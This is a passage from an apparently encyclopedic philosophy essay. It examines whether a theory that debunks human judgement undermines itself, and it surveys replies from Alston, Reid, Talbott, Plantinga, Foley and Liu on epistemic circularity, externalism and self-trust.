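Liu also asks why the theory should be only a partial defeater for itself. Whatever explanation Ruth gives comes from the judgement she distrusts, so a critic can apply the theory to the explanation too. She has an answer if she has measured how much people overrate evidence, for example with sealed envelopes. If she hasn't, she is guessing, and she will be tempted to guess an amount small enough to keep her theory credible but large enough to discredit the opinions she dislikes.

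Ruth might exempt the theory from its own verdict instead of lowering her confidence. Elga has argued, in the debate about how to respond to disagreement, that a consistent fundamental rule must be dogmatic about its own correctness, because a rule that recommended switching to a rival would give conflicting advice. Liu replies that there is more than one way to be consistent. Ruth would be just as consistent if she dropped her theory, so she needs another reason to keep it.

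### Repairing the boat at sea

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher of science, compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. In the same way, Ruth can test her memory against written records while trusting her eyes, and test her eyes with a ruler while trusting her memory of how to use one. Alston similarly says that people can perhaps isolate and successfully argue for any single assumption, but not for "the whole lot all at once". He compares this with the view of the American philosophers Charles Peirce and John Dewey that every inquiry takes some beliefs for granted, and that people can question those beliefs only in another inquiry that takes others for granted.

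Scientists have long studied vision in this way. They used their eyes to discover how eyes mislead people, and the discoveries didn't discredit vision as a whole. Instead, scientists learned when to trust it and when to use a ruler. If Ruth goes on like this, she will end up with a list of particular faults in human judgement and some ways to correct for them, which will be more useful to her than a general verdict that human judgement is bad.

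Someone who accepts the debunking theory has to give up any version of it on which all her faculties are unreliable at once, since she always relies on some of them to check the others. Checking and revising her beliefs in this way also doesn't guarantee that she gets closer to the truth. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him can test each suspicion against his other suspicions, fix any inconsistencies, and end up surer than ever. The method works only if a person has enough sound beliefs to expose the unsound ones.

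### Being reliable without being able to show it

Some philosophers would say that Ruth doesn't have to show anything. Externalists hold that facts a believer can't check may justify her beliefs. Reliabilists, the best-known externalists, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable faculty produced it. On their view, if Ruth's judgement is reliable, the conclusions she reaches with it are justified, even if she can't prove that it is reliable.

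Alston, whose views are close to these, uses them to defend circular arguments. Imagine a long list of things that people have believed because of what they saw, with a note beside each about whether it was true. Suppose that 97 per cent were true. The list seems to show that sight is reliable, but whoever wrote the notes had to look. This is epistemic circularity, and Alston distinguishes it from the plainer fault of using the conclusion as a premise. The claim that sight is reliable isn't on the list. The person who wrote the list only took it for granted in practice. Alston argues as follows:

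1. A person is justified in believing what she seems to see if she has no overriding reason to think otherwise.
2. She doesn't first have to be justified in believing that sight is reliable.
3. So she can be justified in believing the notes on the list before she has any justified opinion about the reliability of sight.
4. The list then justifies her in believing that sight is reliable.

Alston admits that this argument can't convince people who really doubt their sight, because they won't accept the notes. But he thinks it can help someone who still relies on her sight and wonders whether she has any reason to. He also admits that nobody can justify everything she relies on, because anyone who tried to defend every premise she used would soon arrive back at the claim she set out to defend. Alston thinks this should humble philosophers, but that it doesn't make people any less able to know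 things.

A crystal-ball gazer can use the same defence. If the ball is reliable, she is justified in believing what she sees in it. She can then use it to check its past answers, find that they were true, and conclude that it is reliable. Alston himself raised this objection in a later book. The encyclopedia quotes his complaint that such a defence offers "a stone instead of bread", because we wanted to find out which sources to trust and have learned only that a reliable source could be used to show its own reliability. An essay in *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) calls his position surprisingly divided, since he held that circular arguments can justify a belief but can't give it some other desirable standing. Bondy's *Against epistemic circularity* tentatively concludes that such arguments are never legitimate.

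William Talbott, by contrast, thinks circularity as such is not a fallacy. In his view, it looks like one only if we picture reasoning as a chain, in which each belief gets its support from an earlier one. He prefers to think of a reasoner as bringing all her beliefs into balance, and one of his examples is a person reasoning about the reliability of her own memory. Suppose an old man keeps finding letters he doesn't remember opening and appointments he doesn't remember making, and concludes that his memory is getting worse. He has to rely on his memory of these incidents to find fault with his memory, but his conclusion is obviously sensible. A poor memory that still keeps some things explains both why the letters are unfamiliar and why he can recall finding them.

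This helps Ruth, because it shows that a faculty can supply evidence of its own faults without undermining that evidence. But the old man concludes only that his memory is poor, and if he concluded that it was worthless, he would lose his reason for thinking so.

Plantinga and Talbott have argued about a more drastic case. Talbott denies the step in Plantinga's argument against naturalism that goes from a low probability that our faculties are reliable to a defeater. In *It's No Illusion*, Plantinga defends the step by comparing the naturalist to someone who comes to believe she has taken a drug that makes all the faculties unreliable in 95 per cent of those who take it.

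How confident this person should be that she is immune depends on whether she would notice the damage. Suppose most victims' minds fill with obvious nonsense, and only one victim in 100 has thoughts as orderly as hers. Of 10,000 people who take the drug, the 500 who are immune have orderly thoughts, and so do 95 of the 9,500 victims. She should then be about 84 per cent confident that she is immune. But if every victim's thoughts seem orderly to the victim, her own orderly thoughts are no evidence that she is immune, and she should be only 5 per cent confident. She also has to judge for herself whether her thoughts are orderly, and a damaged mind may be bad at that.

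Externalism doesn't fully solve Ruth's problem, because the theory she accepts gives her a reason to doubt her own judgement. Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, reports that externalists and their opponents typically agree that evidence a person has can defeat a belief that would otherwise be justified. The first step of Alston's defence also requires that there be no such defeating evidence. Externalism can explain how Ruth was justified in trusting her judgement while she did the research, and so in adopting the theory. But it doesn't let her go on trusting her judgement as before once she has adopted it. Similarly, if a mechanic tells a driver that her fuel gauge is probably broken, the possibility that it still works doesn't justify her in continuing to rely on it.

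### Trusting oneself by default

Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that a person's trust in her faculties was never supposed to rest on an argument. *Epistemic Circularity* and *Sin and Knowledge* both report his comparison with a man whose honesty is in question. It would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking the man, since he would say he was honest whether or not he was. Reid thought every argument for the reliability of our faculties has the same problem, because it relies on those faculties. He concluded that we trust them by nature and that it is foolish to demand more.

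*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to judge its own reliability. If so, asking the man about his honesty is a problem only because his word is in doubt on every subject. Ruth should therefore worry less about the circularity of her reasoning and more about how good her reasons are for doubting her judgement.

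In *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, Alston (1985) presents Reid's case against sceptics as a dilemma. A sceptic who distrusts all his faculties has no grounds for anything he says, and Reid has no argument to offer him. A sceptic who trusts reason but wants it to certify the senses is being arbitrary, since he can't certify reason without using it. This is why Reid remarks that reason and perception came out of the same shop.

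The dilemma works well against people who distrust the senses or moral intuition merely because nobody has proved them reliable. It does little against Ruth, who has a particular reason for distrust. Reid's comparison may even make her position worse. He asks what would stop a maker who had put one piece of false ware into his hands from putting in another, meaning that it makes no sense to suspect perception and spare reason. But someone who has actually found one bad piece has some reason to inspect the rest of what the shop sold her, so Ruth might start to wonder whether her memory is reliable. That reason isn't conclusive, because the same shop can sell both good and bad pieces.

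Alston adds to Reid's defence that when people trust their faculties, they find that the faculties largely support one another. He points out that it could have gone otherwise. Someone might remember making discoveries that implied that memory is unreliable, or scientists who studied perception might have found that what people perceive has no regular connection with the facts. "But it is not so," Alston writes. Anyone who accepts a global debunking theory thinks that it is so, or something very like it, so only people who reject such theories can use Alston's point.

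Plantinga thinks this natural trust can't outweigh a doubt about all our faculties, for the same reason that his naturalist can't recover from her doubt by testing her faculties. But if Ruth's doubt covers only one faculty, it doesn't affect her natural trust in the others.

In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, Foley starts from much the same place as Reid. Descartes tried to prove that God would not let him be mistaken about what he couldn't doubt. Some recent philosophers have argued from theories of meaning or belief that most of our beliefs must be true. Foley points out that they all have to trust the reasoning that led to their theories, so none can rule out widespread error without begging the question. Any remotely normal life therefore requires people to trust themselves to some extent. But Foley doesn't think this refutes the sceptic, who can still argue by reductio.

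For Foley, a person is rational if her opinions could survive her own most severe criticism. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* quotes his admission that even a brain in a vat with massively unreliable opinions could be rational in this sense. So a person can be entitled to trust herself and still be wrong about nearly everything. Ruth's most severe criticism of her own opinions is her theory, so the standard is harder for her to meet than it sounds. Self-trust entitles her to begin investigating with the judgement she has, but not to ignore what she finds.

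### Using the theory without believing it

Many examiners mark scripts with the candidates' names covered. They only have to think that they might be biased and that covering the names takes little effort. Ruth could treat her theory in the same way, by asking colleagues to check her work and writing down in advance what would change her mind. This avoids the problem of self-undermining, since she isn't claiming that the theory is true. But she has no reason yet to think that anybody's opinion is unjustified, just as an examiner who covers the names has no reason yet to change last year's marks.

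Liu thinks a sceptic can keep a stronger argument than this. The argument is that philosophers should suspend judgement about philosophical claims because equally able and well-informed philosophers disagree about nearly everything. It faces the same problem as conciliationism, because able philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Liu concedes that the argument may defeat the ordinary justification for its own premises, but argues that they can still be practically justified. A belief is practically justified if holding it can be expected to serve people's general interest in living well, even without evidence for it.

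In Liu's example, Sam says that the library opens at 8 a.m. and Emma says 9. You have no reason to trust either of them more, and nothing urgent depends on the answer, so you suspend judgement. The rule that you should suspend judgement in such cases undermines itself in the same way, but it still saves people from hasty decisions, so Liu thinks those who accept it can reasonably go on believing it. Liu compares them to people who can't answer the arguments for scepticism about the external world but still reasonably believe in trees and furniture.

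One problem is that everyone else can claim a practical justification too. Liu accepts this, and allows that someone might hold on to a disputed moral principle because believing it serves people's general interests. But then the argument no longer requires anyone to suspend judgement if they can say that their view helps people to live well.

The rule's good record also comes from cases like the library, where anyone can check the doors. It doesn't follow that the rule does any good in philosophy. And if the reasons for the premises are practical, so is the reason for the conclusion. The sceptic can advise philosophers that suspending judgement would be good for them, but she hasn't shown that their opinions lack support. If she only wants to unsettle people's opinions, she could use the argument as Sextus used his ladder, without believing the premises.

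Alston once gave a practical defence of perception and other ordinary sources of belief. He argued that people can't look into any question without some way of forming beliefs, and that it would be extremely difficult to replace the ways they have, so it is reasonable to go on using them. The encyclopedia objects that sceptics deny that the resulting beliefs are justified, not that it is reasonable to go on using these sources. Alston later gave up the argument.

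### Matching the reply to the theory

The table below divides theories that cover all of a person's faculties into two levels of severity. "Partial" means that all her faculties are somewhat unreliable, and "global" means that she has no reason left to rely on any of them.

| Reply | Local | Partial | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against an independent source | Works if a faculty outside the theory can read the result | Works if the source's mistakes don't coincide with hers | Can at most count against random error |
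| Lower her confidence in the theory | Needed only if there is an overlap | Works if the evidence for the theory is strong, but well-supported targets survive too | Ends in suspended judgement about the theory |
| Repair her beliefs one at a time | Works | Works if most of her beliefs are sound | Fails, because she has nothing sound to stand on |
| Appeal to reliability that she can't show | Justifies her use of the faculties she has no reason to doubt | Explains how she could have been justified in adopting the theory, but doesn't restore her full trust | Fails, because the theory is a defeater |
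| Trust herself by default | Works for the faculties outside the theory | Entitles her to start investigating | Fails once she has a specific reason for doubt |
| Use the theory without believing it | Works as a precaution | Works as a precaution | Can support advice to suspend judgement, but can't show that beliefs are unjustified |
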